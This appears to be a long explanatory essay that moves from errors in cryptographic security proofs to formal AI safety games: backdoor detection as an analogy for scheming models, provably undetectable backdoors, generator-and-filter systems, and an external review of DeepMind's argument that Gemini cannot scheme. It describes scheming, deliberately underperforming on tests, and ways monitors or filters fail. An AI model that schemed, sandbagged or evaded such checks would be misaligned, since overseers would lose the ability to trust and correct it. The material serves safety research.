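OAEP is a way of mixing a message with random bits before encrypting it with a public-key function such as RSA. Bellare and Rogaway introduced it with a security proof in 1994, and it became popular as a provably secure way to use RSA. In 2001 Shoup showed that the proof didn't support that claim.

The gap concerned adversaries that can get ciphertexts decrypted. In the weaker version of the game, an adversary can request decryptions only before it receives the ciphertext it has to attack. In the stronger version, it can also request them afterwards, for any ciphertext except that one. The stronger version matters in practice because an attacker may intercept a message, then send altered copies to the receiver and observe how the receiver reacts.

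Pointcheval (2009) says in lecture slides that the 1994 reduction covered the weaker game, but that people widely believed OAEP was secure in the stronger one "without any further analysis of the reduction". The reduction had been public for seven years, and any reader could have noticed which game it covered.

Pointcheval and three colleagues proved security in the stronger game the same year, using a chain of games. They had to assume that nobody can feasibly recover even a particular part of the public-key function's input from its output, whereas the original assumption was only that nobody can feasibly recover the whole input. For RSA, the new assumption follows from the original one, so their proof covers the main practical use of OAEP.

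The repaired proof still didn't cover everything an attacker might do. Also in 2001, James Manger showed how to attack a version of OAEP with RSA by observing how long a failed decryption took or which error message came back. The adversary in the security games gets neither kind of information. Barthe reports that researchers later extended a machine-checked proof for OAEP to the low-level code that a processor runs, and checked that the compiler hadn't introduced timing leaks by making the program branch on secrets.

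### Proved, standardised and then broken

Rogaway published OCB2 in 2004, with a security proof, as a fast way to protect messages from being read or altered. The International Organization for Standardization adopted it in 2009. In 2018 cryptographers found practical attacks that let an adversary forge messages the receiver would accept as genuine.

The mistake in OCB2's security proof was in how its parts fitted together. OCB2 relies on a component that is secure only when used within certain restrictions, which OCB2 didn't always follow. A referee could have confirmed that the component was secure within those restrictions, and that OCB2 was secure given a secure component, and still have missed that OCB2 broke the restrictions.

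Koblitz and Menezes list ten notable proofs with errors, seven of them from the proceedings of Crypto and Eurocrypt, two of the field's most prestigious conferences. Papers explaining the errors appeared 2 to 11 years after the papers with the proofs. Koblitz and Menezes blame strict conference deadlines for authors and reviewers, and the habit of putting proofs in appendices that reviewers aren't expected to read. Meanwhile, the number of papers on the main cryptography preprint server rose from fewer than four a week in 2002 to 24 a week in 2018.

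We can't estimate from these lists what share of security proofs are wrong, because Koblitz and Menezes collected failures and nobody has checked a random sample. An error in a proof doesn't always mean the scheme is insecure. The triple-encryption proof was repairable, and a proof for one widely used tamper check still holds with a looser bound, but a scheme called XLS turned out to be completely insecure. Koblitz and Menezes advise assuming that a scheme with a flawed proof is insecure until somebody shows otherwise.

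### Correct proofs about the wrong game

Even an error-free proof can mislead users if its game leaves out a real attack, as happened more than once in the early history of TLS.

In 2001 Hugo Krawczyk proved that a method TLS used to combine encryption with a tamper check was secure, and assured users that existing implementations were safe. He simplified his model by leaving out padding (the filler that completes the last block of a message) and assuming that the sender chose a fresh random starting value for every packet.

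In 2003 Canvel and colleagues recovered parts of an encrypted message by sending altered ciphertexts to a receiver and working out, for instance from its reply time, whether it had rejected them for bad padding or a failed tamper check. In 2011 Duong and Rizzo exploited the fact that TLS 1.0 reused the last block of the previous ciphertext as the next starting value instead of choosing a fresh one.

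The designers had meanwhile changed TLS so that the two kinds of rejection took nearly the same time. In 2011 Paterson, Ristenpart and Shrimpton proved that the revised version was secure if the adversary couldn't learn why a decryption had failed, and warned that the result might not apply otherwise. Two years later Paterson and AlFardan used the small remaining difference in timing to attack it. TLS 1.3 dropped this way of encrypting in 2018.

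Bluetooth's failure came from a mathematical simplification. When two devices pair, each sends the other a point on a curve, with coordinates x and y. Both devices then show a six-digit number, and the owner confirms that the numbers match. In 2009 Yehuda Lindell published what he called a rigorous proof that this was secure. In 2018 Biham and Neumann presented an attack that worked against all Bluetooth implementations.

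The attacker intercepts the two points and changes each y to 0. The real protocol calculates the six-digit number from the x coordinates alone, so the numbers still match. With probability ¼, both devices end up with a key of zero, which the attacker knows. Lindell's proof treated each point as a single abstract object, and his version of the protocol calculated the number from the whole object, so the owner would almost always have seen two different numbers and stopped the attack.

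### Bounds too loose to be useful

Even when a referee confirms that a scheme, its definition and its proof are all sound, the proven bound may guarantee nothing at realistic parameter sizes. Koblitz and Menezes measure this weakness by the reduction's tightness gap, the factor by which breaking the scheme could be easier than solving the underlying hard problem. If solving the problem takes 2¹²⁸ steps and the gap is 2⁴⁰, the proof guarantees only that breaking the scheme takes at least about 2⁸⁸ steps.

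Koblitz and Menezes's most extreme example is a generator that produces random-looking bits by repeatedly squaring a number modulo n, where n is hard to factor. A theorem about growing key lengths showed that a user could safely take a number of bits proportional to log log n after each squaring. Some people interpreted this as 9 bits for a 768-bit n. When Koblitz and Menezes put these values into the best concrete bounds available, one of them guaranteed security only against adversaries with a running time below a huge negative number, so the theorem, though correct, offered no protection at that size.

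A bound can also weaken as the number of users grows. The classic security definitions for encryption and signatures cover one user at a time. If an attacker can target all n users for about the same effort as targeting one, a chance of ε against each user becomes a chance of up to about nε of breaking into at least one account. With 2³⁰ users (about a billion) and a chance of 2⁻⁴⁰ against each, the overall chance can be as high as about one in a thousand.

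A loose bound may just mean that nobody has found a better proof, or it may mean that the scheme is easier to break than the underlying problem is to solve. The bound alone doesn't show which is true.

### The argument over "provable security"

Neal Koblitz, one of the inventors of elliptic-curve cryptography, and Alfred Menezes began their critique of security proofs with *Another Look at "Provable Security"* (2004). They argued that the theorem-and-proof style of mathematics had limited relevance to cryptography and often led to confusing and misleading papers. They prefer to call a security proof an "argument" because they think "proof" suggests complete certainty and discourages all but a small group of specialists from questioning it, whereas any well-educated person can try to follow an argument and raise doubts.

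Oded Goldreich, Jonathan Katz and Yehuda Lindell defended the opposite view. According to Koblitz and Menezes, the three hold that rigorous proof has been turning cryptography "from an art to a science", and that anything less is only heuristic. Koblitz and Menezes reply that people who hold this view can't also treat mistakes in proofs as minor, because a mistake removes the guarantee the proof was meant to provide.

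Koblitz and Menezes agree with Katz more than this exchange suggests. They share his view that it would be snobbery to reject cryptographic proofs for falling short of the standards of pure mathematics. They accept that writing a proof forces authors to be precise, can expose a weak point in a design, and lets testers focus on attacks that the theorem doesn't rule out. Their examples also support the case for formal definitions. Critics could identify the missing padding and the missing coordinate because Krawczyk and Lindell had written down their models.

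The dispute became more technical in 2012, when Koblitz and Menezes criticised a 2006 proof by Bellare about HMAC. HMAC is a widely used method of attaching a short tag to a message so that a receiver who shares a secret key can tell whether anyone has altered the message. It uses a hash function, which processes the message block by block with a smaller "compression function". Bellare showed that if the compression function's outputs look random to anyone without the key, then so do the tags produced by NMAC, a close relative of HMAC.

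To turn this into a practical guarantee, Bellare had to estimate how hard the compression function was to attack. He assumed that the best general attack was guessing the key. For messages of up to 2²⁰ blocks, this assumption gave security up to about 2⁴⁴ queries with the hash function MD5 and 2⁶⁰ with SHA-1.

Koblitz and Menezes objected that the solver in Bellare's reduction needs a pair of messages that maximises a certain probability. Such a pair must exist, but nobody knows a feasible way to find it. If the proof can use a solver with unobtainable information built in, its assumption must also hold against attacks with such information built in, and some of these do much better than guessing the key.

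One such attack uses the input for which the fifth bit of the compression function's output is most often 1, across all possible keys. Finding this input would be infeasible, but an attacker who had it could ask for the output and check the fifth bit. A 1 would be slight evidence that the output came from the compression function rather than a random function. When Koblitz and Menezes repeated the calculation with attacks of this type, the guarantee fell to at most 2²² (about 4 million) queries for MD5 and 2³⁰ for SHA-1.

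Bellare replied by email that security proofs with concrete numbers inherently allow such solvers, and that he hadn't expected readers to be unfamiliar with this. Many theorists also prefer this approach, arguing that a scheme secure even against attackers with unobtainable information must be secure against real ones. Koblitz and Menezes answer that such a theorem also needs a stronger assumption, which is hard to test because nobody can run the attacks it is supposed to rule out.

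Bellare's reply reasonably defends the theorem, but it doesn't justify the figures of 2⁴⁴ and 2⁶⁰, which came from considering only attacks that somebody could actually carry out. Barthe notes that researchers have machine-checked a security proof for HMAC. A proof checker can confirm that a conclusion follows from an assumption about the compression function, but people still have to decide which attacks to consider when they quantify that assumption.

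## Which AI safety claims have been stated as games and proved?

Some researchers have stated AI safety claims the way cryptographers do, by precisely defining a game with an adversary and proving a theorem about it. Two of these games resemble parts of a control evaluation. In one, a defender monitors a running model to detect when a hidden behaviour switches on. In the other, an attacker tries to make an AI system produce an unacceptable result, sometimes with a filter in place to block it.

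### The backdoor game

A backdoor is a change that makes a model behave differently on a particular input, the trigger, but normally on almost everything else. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) use backdoors as an analogy for a scheming model, which behaves well in training and badly on rare inputs that suggest training is over. In their game, a defender tries to recognise the trigger when it arrives.

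The game uses functions that output 0 or 1. F is the class of functions the attacker may use. D, a probability distribution over inputs, stands for the training data in the analogy.

1. The defender commits to a detection strategy.
2. The attacker, who knows the strategy, chooses D and an original function f from F.
3. Chance picks the trigger, x\*, at random from D.
4. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f\* from F. It must differ from f on the trigger, but the two may disagree on at most a share ε of inputs drawn from D.
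5. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input or f\* with the trigger.
6. The defender wins by accepting the original function or rejecting the backdoored one. It also wins if the attacker's f\* breaks the rules.

The defender can read the full description of the function it receives and run it on other inputs, but it never sees f and f\* side by side. A defender that guesses wins half the time.

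The limit ε keeps the backdoor hard to notice in ordinary testing, for the same reason that tests tend to miss a model's rare accidental failures.

A class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if a single detection strategy wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker. Christiano and colleagues call the adversary "shorthand for a universal quantifier", which is the logical term for "for every". The full definition requires one strategy that works for every D and every f, meaning that its chance of winning against the worst possible f\*, averaged over random triggers, is at least 1 − δ.

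The worst f\* in this definition corresponds to the worst policy π in a control evaluation. A red team has to search for that policy, but here the rules specify exactly which functions the attacker may use, so a mathematician can prove claims about all of them.

### Why the attacker can't choose the trigger

Suppose there are a million equally likely inputs, and each function in F outputs 1 on exactly one of them and 0 on all the others. The attacker chooses the function f that outputs 1 on input a, and chance then picks the trigger. Unless the trigger is a, f outputs 0 on it, so f\* has to be the function in F that outputs 1 on the trigger. The defender can therefore win almost every time by rejecting whenever the function outputs 1 on the input that came with it.

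If the attacker also chooses the trigger, it can pick two inputs, a and b, at random. The original function marks only a, the backdoored function marks only b, and the trigger is a. The two functions disagree on only two inputs in a million. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the backdoored function with the input a. In both cases, it sees a function that marks one random input, along with a second, unrelated random input. It therefore can't do better than guess, even with unlimited computing power.

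The problem is that f and f\* are symmetrical, since each is a slightly altered version of the other. Picking the trigger at random, after f is chosen but before f\* is, breaks the symmetry. The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a companion essay to the paper, explains that an unconstrained adversary always wins, but any particular constraint may be unrealistic.

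This constraint is serious for AI control because a control evaluation lets the hostile model choose when to attack. But a monitor in a control protocol can often judge whether an action looks harmful. The backdoor game doesn't define harm, so its defender can only try to determine whether the function's answer is the one the original would have given.

### How small must the change be?

The answer depends on how flexible the class F is. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures this flexibility as the largest number of inputs that functions in a class can label in every possible way. The class of functions that label exactly one input 1 has a VC dimension of 1, because its functions can label any single input 0 or 1 but none of them labels two inputs 1 at once. The functions in a class of dimension 1,000 can produce all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ patterns of 0s and 1s on some set of 1,000 inputs.

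Christiano and colleagues prove that if the defender has unlimited computing time, the best confidence it can achieve is

max(½, 1 − Θ(VC × ε))

The symbol Θ means "in proportion to, up to constant factors", so the defender's chance of losing grows in proportion to VC × ε until the defender can only guess. With the constants from the full proof, the best confidence is at least 1 − 15 × VC × ε and at most 1 − ½(VC − 1)ε, and never falls below ½. For a class of dimension 1,000, this gives the following ranges.

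| ε | Confidence the proof guarantees | Confidence no defender can exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 98.5% | 99.95% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 85% | 99.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 50.05% |

The right-hand column comes from an explicit attack. With ε at one in a million, the attacker takes 1,000 inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. It gives 999 of them a probability of one in a million each and puts the remaining probability on the last. It labels the 999 at random to get f, then flips the label of the trigger to get f\*. The trigger is one of the 999 inputs about 0.1% of the time. When it is, the defender can't tell f from f\*, because a random labelling with one label flipped is still a random labelling. The defender then loses half the time, or about 0.05% of the time overall.

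According to the Alignment Research Center essay, a neural network's VC dimension is close to its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. For a dimension of one billion, the proof guarantees 99% confidence only if ε is below about 1 in 1.5 trillion.

This may be less demanding than it looks. The essay argues that if a deceptive model and a cooperative one disagreed much more often than one time in VC, training would include enough of those disagreements to remove the deceptive behaviour. The essay assumes that developers increase training data in proportion to the number of parameters.

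### Learning the function again

To achieve the guaranteed confidence, the defender tries to predict the original function's output on the suspicious input, for example when the VC dimension is 1,000 and ε is one in a million.

1. It draws about 200,000 random inputs and records what the function it received outputs on each.
2. It uses these examples, and nothing else about the function, to predict the answer on the suspicious input.
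3. It repeats this many times with fresh samples and takes a majority vote.
4. It rejects if the vote differs from the function's actual output.

If the defender has received f\*, a sample may contain bad inputs, on which f\* and f disagree, and the prediction from such a sample can't be trusted. At most one input in a million is bad, so a sample of 200,000 contains a bad input at most 20% of the time. A larger sample would make the predictions more accurate but would be more likely to contain a bad input, which is why the theorem requires ε to be small compared with 1/VC.

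Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth's 1994 prediction method has an error rate of at most the VC dimension divided by the sample size. Here that bound is 1,000/200,000, or 0.5%.

Suppose the defender has received the original function. The vote is wrong only if more than half the predictions are wrong. This happens at most 1% of the time, because otherwise the average error rate would be above 0.5%.

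If the defender has received the backdoored function, the vote can go wrong only if at least a quarter of the predictions are wrong on good samples or at least a quarter of the samples contain a bad input. By the same reasoning as before, the chance of that many prediction errors is at most 2%. On average, at most a fifth of the samples are bad, so with 2,000 repetitions the chance that at least a quarter are bad is below 1 in 20,000. The coin toss makes the two cases equally likely, so the defender loses at most about 1.5% of the time, which gives the 98.5% in the table.

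Christiano and colleagues explain the result by saying that when ε is this small, the attacker has to choose a very strange function, and learning from a sample tends to produce a more normal one. They also show that replacing the suspicious function with a randomly chosen neighbour gives almost the same guarantee.

### Defenders with limited time

The prediction method in the proof takes exponential time, so nobody could run it on a large model. Christiano and colleagues therefore also ask what a defender can do in polynomial time if ε is small enough. If an efficient algorithm can learn the class from examples, the defender can use it in the vote, so the class is efficiently defendable too.

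A defender can sometimes do much better than relearning the function, as with decision trees. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf, which holds a 0 or a 1. Suppose the inputs are uniformly random, the trees have at most 1,000 leaves, and ε is below one in 10 billion. The defender rejects whenever the tree checks 17 or more different bits before reaching a leaf.

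In the original tree, a random input rarely takes such a long path. Each leaf at the end of one receives less than one input in 100,000, so together they receive less than 1% of inputs. In the backdoored tree, the trigger almost always takes a long path. The two trees disagree on every input that shares the trigger's leaf in both trees, so these inputs can make up no more than a share ε of all inputs. If the trigger's path in both trees checked 16 bits or fewer, they would make up at least one in 4.3 billion, which is more than ε. At least one of the two paths must therefore be long, and more than 99% of the time the original tree's path is not, so the backdoored tree's must be.

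This defence takes about as long as running the tree once and needs no examples. Christiano and colleagues call it "mechanistic" because it examines how the function reaches its answer. They warn that such defences may be harder to find for other kinds of function. Their colleague Thomas Read found two logical formulas that disagree on a single input. When the backdoored formula processes that input, nothing unusual happens at any individual step.

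Christiano and colleagues prove a negative result for general circuits, which are networks of logic gates roughly as expressive as neural networks. They assume that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and that programs can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly tell which of two equivalent programs a scrambled one came from. Cryptographers showed in 2021 how to scramble programs this way under well-studied hardness assumptions. Given both assumptions, Christiano and colleagues show through a short chain of game hops that an attacker can build a polynomial-size circuit that differs from the original only on the trigger, and that no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guess.

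Christiano and colleagues leave open whether circuits with few layers, which are hard to learn under a standard assumption, are efficiently defendable.

### Inspecting a model before it runs

The backdoor game gives the defender a particular input because judging a model without one seems even harder. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can hide backdoors in certain models so well that no efficient test will find them, even with full access to the model. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) prove a stronger result in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* for a restricted class of deep networks, whose backdoored and honest versions are so similar statistically that even unlimited computing power can't reliably tell them apart.

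Neither result rules out a defence applied while the model is running. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse one that adds random noise to each input, much like the randomized smoothing used to protect image classifiers. This defence works only if the defender knows roughly how much an attacker will alter an input, and an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can plan the attack to get past it.

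Christiano and colleagues also describe concurrent work by Goldwasser, Shafer and others, in which the defender queries a model that may contain a backdoor and only has to recover answers that are accurate on average, without detecting anything. These researchers found efficient ways to do this for functions that are close to linear or polynomial.

### How far does the analogy with scheming hold?

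In the analogy, the attacker stands for the training process. Nobody deliberately builds a scheming model, but we don't know what training will produce. In *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, a short talk about the paper, Hilton (2024) describes the adversary as a worst-case assumption about training.

The game's main flaw, acknowledged in the paper that introduced it, is that a scheming model wouldn't misbehave on an input drawn at random from its training data. It would choose when to misbehave by reasoning about whether it was still in training. The learn-and-vote defence depends on fresh samples being likely to miss the trigger, so it may succeed because of the unrealistic rule that makes the game winnable.

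If ordinary training produced a scheming model once, learning the function again from similar data could produce another, and a majority vote among several schemers would give no protection. Methods that favour "normal" functions might not help either. The Alignment Research Center essay notes a worry that they could favour deception, because the kind of goal-directed reasoning behind it may be simple and general.

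The negative result for circuits doesn't fully carry over to real models either. Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce the cryptographic construction in the proof, although trained networks are already hard for people to understand. The attacker in the proof also uses a secret key, and a defender who had the key could easily detect the backdoor. Developers of a real model can watch the whole training process, which might give them a similar advantage. Hilton suggests looking for the point in training when the hidden behaviour appears.

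The essay proposes changing the game to deal with some of these problems. For example, the defender could see a record of the attacker's computation, or the attacker could choose the trigger, as long as it met some condition that took a lot of computation to check. The second change would be closer to a control evaluation, in which a hostile model has to work out from limited evidence whether it is a good time to attack.

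### A game for whole AI systems

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) proposes a much broader game that covers chatbots, classifiers and agents. In its model, an AI system learns from data, possibly over several rounds, and then responds to prompts. A prompt may come with context, such as the developer's instructions or text retrieved by a tool.

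A condition called φ is true if a result is acceptable, given the prompt and the context, and false otherwise. Acceptability covers correctness, usefulness and harmlessness. The attacker wins if it makes the system produce a result for which φ is false.

The attacker always chooses the final prompt. The definition also lists four further powers, which an evaluator can grant or withhold:

- seeing the model itself, after particular rounds of training or at the end
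- altering the training data in particular rounds
- supplying the context that accompanies the prompt
- sending queries to the finished model and reading its results

Someone who plants hostile text on a website can supply context to any agent that reads it. A supplier of training data can alter the data but might never see the model. Listing what each attacker can do makes it obvious when two security claims concern different attackers.

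A second rule, ψ, cancels wins that are too easy. For example, an attacker who can rewrite all the training data could teach the model that elephants can fly and then win by asking whether they can.

The separate requirement that the system work properly without an attacker is called completeness, and it resembles the usefulness score in a control evaluation. A system is p-complete if φ is true with probability at least p, for every efficient method of choosing the prompt and context. The method can't look at the trained model. The attacker's advantage is then

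advantage = Pr[the attacker gets an unacceptable result] − (1 − p)

If p is 0.98 and an attacker gets an unacceptable result 10% of the time, its advantage is 0.10 − 0.02 = 0.08. Subtracting 0.02 removes failures that would have happened anyway, just as the advantage in IND-CPA excludes success from random guessing.

The completeness requirement is hard to meet because it covers every efficient method of choosing prompts, including one that always asks the system to factor the same 2,048-bit number. A chatbot that can't factor it isn't even 0.1-complete, unless φ counts "I don't know" as an acceptable answer. Cryptographers can require correct decryption for every message because an encryption scheme has one well-defined job, but a general-purpose AI system doesn't. A workable definition would probably have to fix the distribution of prompts, as control evaluations do with their main tasks.

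The game also leaves out the attacker that control researchers care about most, which is the model itself. Villa and colleagues define security as protection against malicious actors other than the model. An attacker who could alter every round of training might create something like a scheming model, but no move in the game lets the model act against its developer on its own.

### Combining a generator with a filter

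Villa and colleagues' main theorem is about a system with a generator that proposes a result and a filter that accepts or rejects it. The user receives the result if the filter accepts it, and an empty reply otherwise. To be acceptable, a result must satisfy two conditions, φ₁ and φ₂. The filter is meant to check φ₁, while the generator is meant to produce results that satisfy φ₂.

Under the theorem, if both parts are complete and secure for their own jobs, the combination is complete and secure for the whole rule. The bound on completeness is

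p ≥ p₁ + p₂ − 1

where p₁ and p₂ are the completeness of the two parts. If these are 0.99 and 0.98, the combination is at least 0.97-complete. The idea is that the combination can fail only when one of its parts fails, so its failure rate, 3%, is at most the sum of theirs, 1% and 2%. The security bound adds up failures under attack in the same way. Its proof is a reduction, which turns any attacker against the combination into an attacker against each part by simulating the other part.

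The published proof is a sketch, and it omits a case. Suppose φ₂ requires a helpful result and φ₁ a harmless one. The generator always gives helpful answers, but 30% of them are harmful, and the filter never makes a mistake. Both parts do their jobs perfectly, so p₁ and p₂ are 1, and the bound implies that the combination is perfect too. But the user receives an empty reply 30% of the time. If an empty reply counts as unhelpful, the combination is at most 0.7-complete.

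Treating empty replies as acceptable would make the theorem hold, but a system that never answers would then be perfectly complete. It is better to replace the single rule with separate measures of harm and usefulness, as control evaluations do. If an empty reply counts as harmless, the user can receive a harmful result only when the filter wrongly accepts one. The chance of harm is then at most the filter's failure rate, and empty replies count as a loss of usefulness.

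This narrower result has the advantage for AI control that developers could use the same filter with many untrusted models. The filter's security guarantee covers anything an efficient attacker can produce, so it should also cover what a hostile generator produces. However, the argument now depends entirely on the filter. Assuming that the filter withstands every efficient attacker means assuming almost everything the developer wants to prove, which is close to the circularity that Naor warns about in cryptographic assumptions.

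### A rule that nobody can apply

An IND-CPA game ends with a referee comparing the adversary's answer with the system that was actually used, which any computer can do. In Villa and colleagues' game, the referee instead has to apply φ, which they describe as "not implementable". They say that no algorithm can define correctness or usefulness for a complex, multi-purpose system, and that users, developers and regulators may disagree about what φ should be.

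A theorem about φ can still be true, because the composition argument, once repaired, works for any rule, including one that nobody can write down. But a developer who wants to use the theorem needs the failure rates of the two parts, and can't measure them without deciding which results are acceptable.

In practice the developer would have to replace φ with human reviewers or an automated test, and the theorem would then apply to the replacement rather than to φ. If reviewers misjudge 2% of results and classify 1% as unacceptable, the true rate of unacceptable results could be as high as 3%. A low average error rate gives little protection against an attacker, who can search for the kinds of result that reviewers misjudge. Control evaluators face a similar difficulty when they use side tasks in place of real harm.

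Villa and colleagues also prove a result in which φ is easy to state, and it is more informative. They consider a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs from n labelled pictures. A strict definition of privacy requires that an attacker who sees the trained model can't tell which of two records was in the training data. If no attacker can identify the record with probability above ½ + ε, the classifier's completeness is at most

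½ + n × ε

The proof reverses the correct training labels one picture at a time. Each change can have only a tiny effect on the model, because otherwise an attacker could detect it. Once all n labels are reversed, the model should call cats "dogs". If the total effect is still small, the model can't have been very good at telling cats from dogs. The proof assumes that the training method works equally well whichever name goes with which animal.

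With 10,000 pictures and ε at one in a million, the classifier is right at most 51% of the time, barely better than chance. But at one in 10,000, the bound exceeds 1, so it rules out nothing. The theorem shows that the strictest form of privacy is incompatible with learning, but it doesn't establish how much privacy a useful classifier could offer. Villa and colleagues suggest deciding which data are confidential instead of protecting every record equally, though they admit that this is another classification problem.

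### Can a good enough filter exist?

The composition theorem assumes a filter that works, but in some settings no efficient filter does. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves under cryptographic assumptions that for some models no efficient filter can separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, and that filtering outputs can also be infeasible.

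Villa and colleagues object to the result about outputs because its proof constructs a new model together with a new standard of harm to match it. Answers that were harmless under the old standard become harmful under the new one, although the filter can't detect any difference. They argue that this contradicts completeness, which requires a system to give acceptable results when nobody is attacking it. They do accept that, in the theorem, the model and the filter can't access whatever determines an output's real harm, since their own φ is inaccessible too.

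The disagreement is partly about the order of moves. In Villa and colleagues' game, φ is fixed before anyone builds or attacks a system. In the output theorem, the attacker's side chooses the standard of harm last, after the original model, so it can pick one that defeats the filter. As in the backdoor game, this extra choice means the defender can't win a game it might otherwise have won. A developer who has already decided what counts as harm can reasonably reply that the theorem is about a different standard.

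The objection doesn't remove the difficulty, though, because the composition theorem doesn't address whether a secure filter exists. The two results are therefore compatible, and Villa and colleagues accept that a filter may need to be about as complex as the generator. That would be a problem for a control protocol in which a weaker, trusted model checks the work of a stronger one. Their objection also doesn't affect the result about prompts. Ball and colleagues concede that the model in that proof may behave in a contrived way, so the result is evidence against a guarantee covering every possible model, but much weaker evidence that filters will fail on the models companies train.

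## What happened when outsiders reviewed developers' safety arguments?

AI companies argue for the safety of their models in prose and diagrams, so reviewers have to judge the arguments without a formal proof to check. Two sets of published reviews are detailed enough to show where reviewers had difficulty. A group of safety specialists reviewed a safety case from Google DeepMind, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed a series of risk reports from Anthropic.

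### DeepMind's case that Gemini couldn't scheme

In 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro model was almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm by scheming. Their argument has two branches.

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both top human-level stealth, meaning the ability to act without its overseers noticing, and basic situational awareness, meaning some understanding of its own circumstances and how to exploit them.
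2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities, because it did poorly on tests of both.

They support the first branch by comparing the model with an employee. Ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging their company, so a model under similar oversight would need to be about as stealthy as those people to succeed. For the second branch, they report five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness.

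If both branches are true, the conclusion follows. The second branch is easier to defend because it needs only one missing ability. Suppose a reader is 90% sure that the model lacks the stealth and 90% sure that it lacks the awareness. If the two judgements are independent, the chance that at least one ability is missing is 1 − 0.1 × 0.1, or 99%. But both could be wrong for the same reason, for example if the model deliberately did badly on all the tests. If they were always wrong together, the chance would be only 90%.

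*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) reports that six people reviewed the safety case, each working about one day a week for three months, or about four person-months in total.

They used a notation called claims, arguments, evidence (CAE). A claim is a statement the developer wants readers to accept, and evidence is material such as test results. An argument explains why the evidence, or a set of smaller claims, supports a larger claim. Each argument needs its own justification, called a side-warrant. For instance, if a developer argues that a model is safe because it can't cause harm in any of four ways, the side-warrant has to explain why there are no other ways it could cause harm.

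Their method, Assurance 2.0, adds a search for defeaters, which are specific doubts that would undermine a step of the safety case if left unanswered. The goal is a case with no credible doubts left that could change its conclusion. Robin Bloomfield co-wrote both the paper and the manifesto for Assurance 2.0, so the paper's favourable assessment of the method isn't neutral.

### What the reviewers found

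Phuong and colleagues never define "severe harm". In another 2025 paper, DeepMind describes it as harm to humanity on a significant scale and leaves the exact threshold to society. Barrett and colleagues thought a review was impossible without a definition, so they defined it themselves as more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

The reviewers also couldn't tell which system the claim was about. DeepMind tested a language model, but its employees would use that model with tools, memory, access permissions and human reviewers. Barrett and colleagues sketched a plausible full system with eleven parts, and DeepMind's tests covered only one of them. The setting was also unclear, because DeepMind said the case applied to "internal deployment", which could mean its own research teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees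 and products that billions of people use.

Several justifications were missing. DeepMind claims in its diagram that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, and lists "threat modelling and examples" as the evidence. Barrett and colleagues found neither in the paper, only a short paragraph making the comparison with employees. DeepMind cited two sources as expert consensus that severe harm requires situational awareness, but one of them also describes alignment failures that don't require it.

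Barrett and colleagues then looked for counter-examples. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, a single bad change got through ordinary checks without anyone needing exceptional stealth.

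These examples refute DeepMind's claim as worded, but they are weaker evidence about scheming. Both failures were accidents, so nobody was trying to get past a suspicious reviewer. Knight Capital's loss also falls below the $1 billion threshold that Barrett and colleagues set. Still, the examples show that one approved change can be enough to cause such a failure, so it is risky to assume that a saboteur would need to stay hidden for long.

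DeepMind's eleven situational awareness tests also provided less evidence than their number suggested. Nine of them checked much the same thing, whether the model noticed that it couldn't finish its task without changing a configuration file, so Barrett and colleagues counted the eleven as about three distinct tests. They judged that the results moderately supported the narrow claim that the model doesn't reliably do what these tests measure, but only weakly supported the claim that it would lack situational awareness in deployment.

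They also object more generally to relying on behavioural tests. Engineers of systems that could cause severe harm typically have to demonstrate failure probabilities of around one in a billion, and no known method can do this by testing a system from the outside. It would take about three billion runs without a failure, because *n* clean runs exclude failure rates above about 3/*n*. The objection applies equally to a control evaluation that relies only on testing.

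The final list contained 20 defeaters, ten of which DeepMind had already noted. Phuong and colleagues thought their case would hold for the near future despite these doubts, but they didn't estimate how much risk remained because of them. Barrett and colleagues hold that a finished safety case should have no unanswered defeaters. Such a strict rule could reward a developer for listing fewer doubts, so it works only if reviewers also look for doubts themselves, as this team did.

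DeepMind clarified its main claim before the project started and could comment on a draft near the end, but the published review contains no reply from the company. Barrett and colleagues couldn't establish whether DeepMind had used the safety case in a deployment decision or meant it as exploratory research. They judged it by the stricter standard for a deployment decision, and some of the omissions would matter less in a research paper. They also praised DeepMind for setting out its argument unusually clearly and publishing its tests, and said the gaps reflect the state of the whole field.

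### Which parts of the review helped?

Before any structured analysis, each reviewer read the paper alone and wrote down doubts. This was the simplest step and among the most productive, because together the notes already contained many of the later findings. The team never followed up on some of the doubts. One was that DeepMind calls its case an argument from inability, yet part of it depends on human oversight, which would make it a control argument. If that is right, DeepMind needed to test the oversight as well as the model.

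The team found the weakness in the first branch by looking for counter-examples and reading the cited sources, and compiled the list of defeaters by going through the argument claim by claim. They also spent a lot of time working out what the system was and how it might cause harm, because DeepMind hadn't published this information. Barrett and colleagues say that if they had been in close contact with the company, they could have rejected the case early and asked for what was missing.

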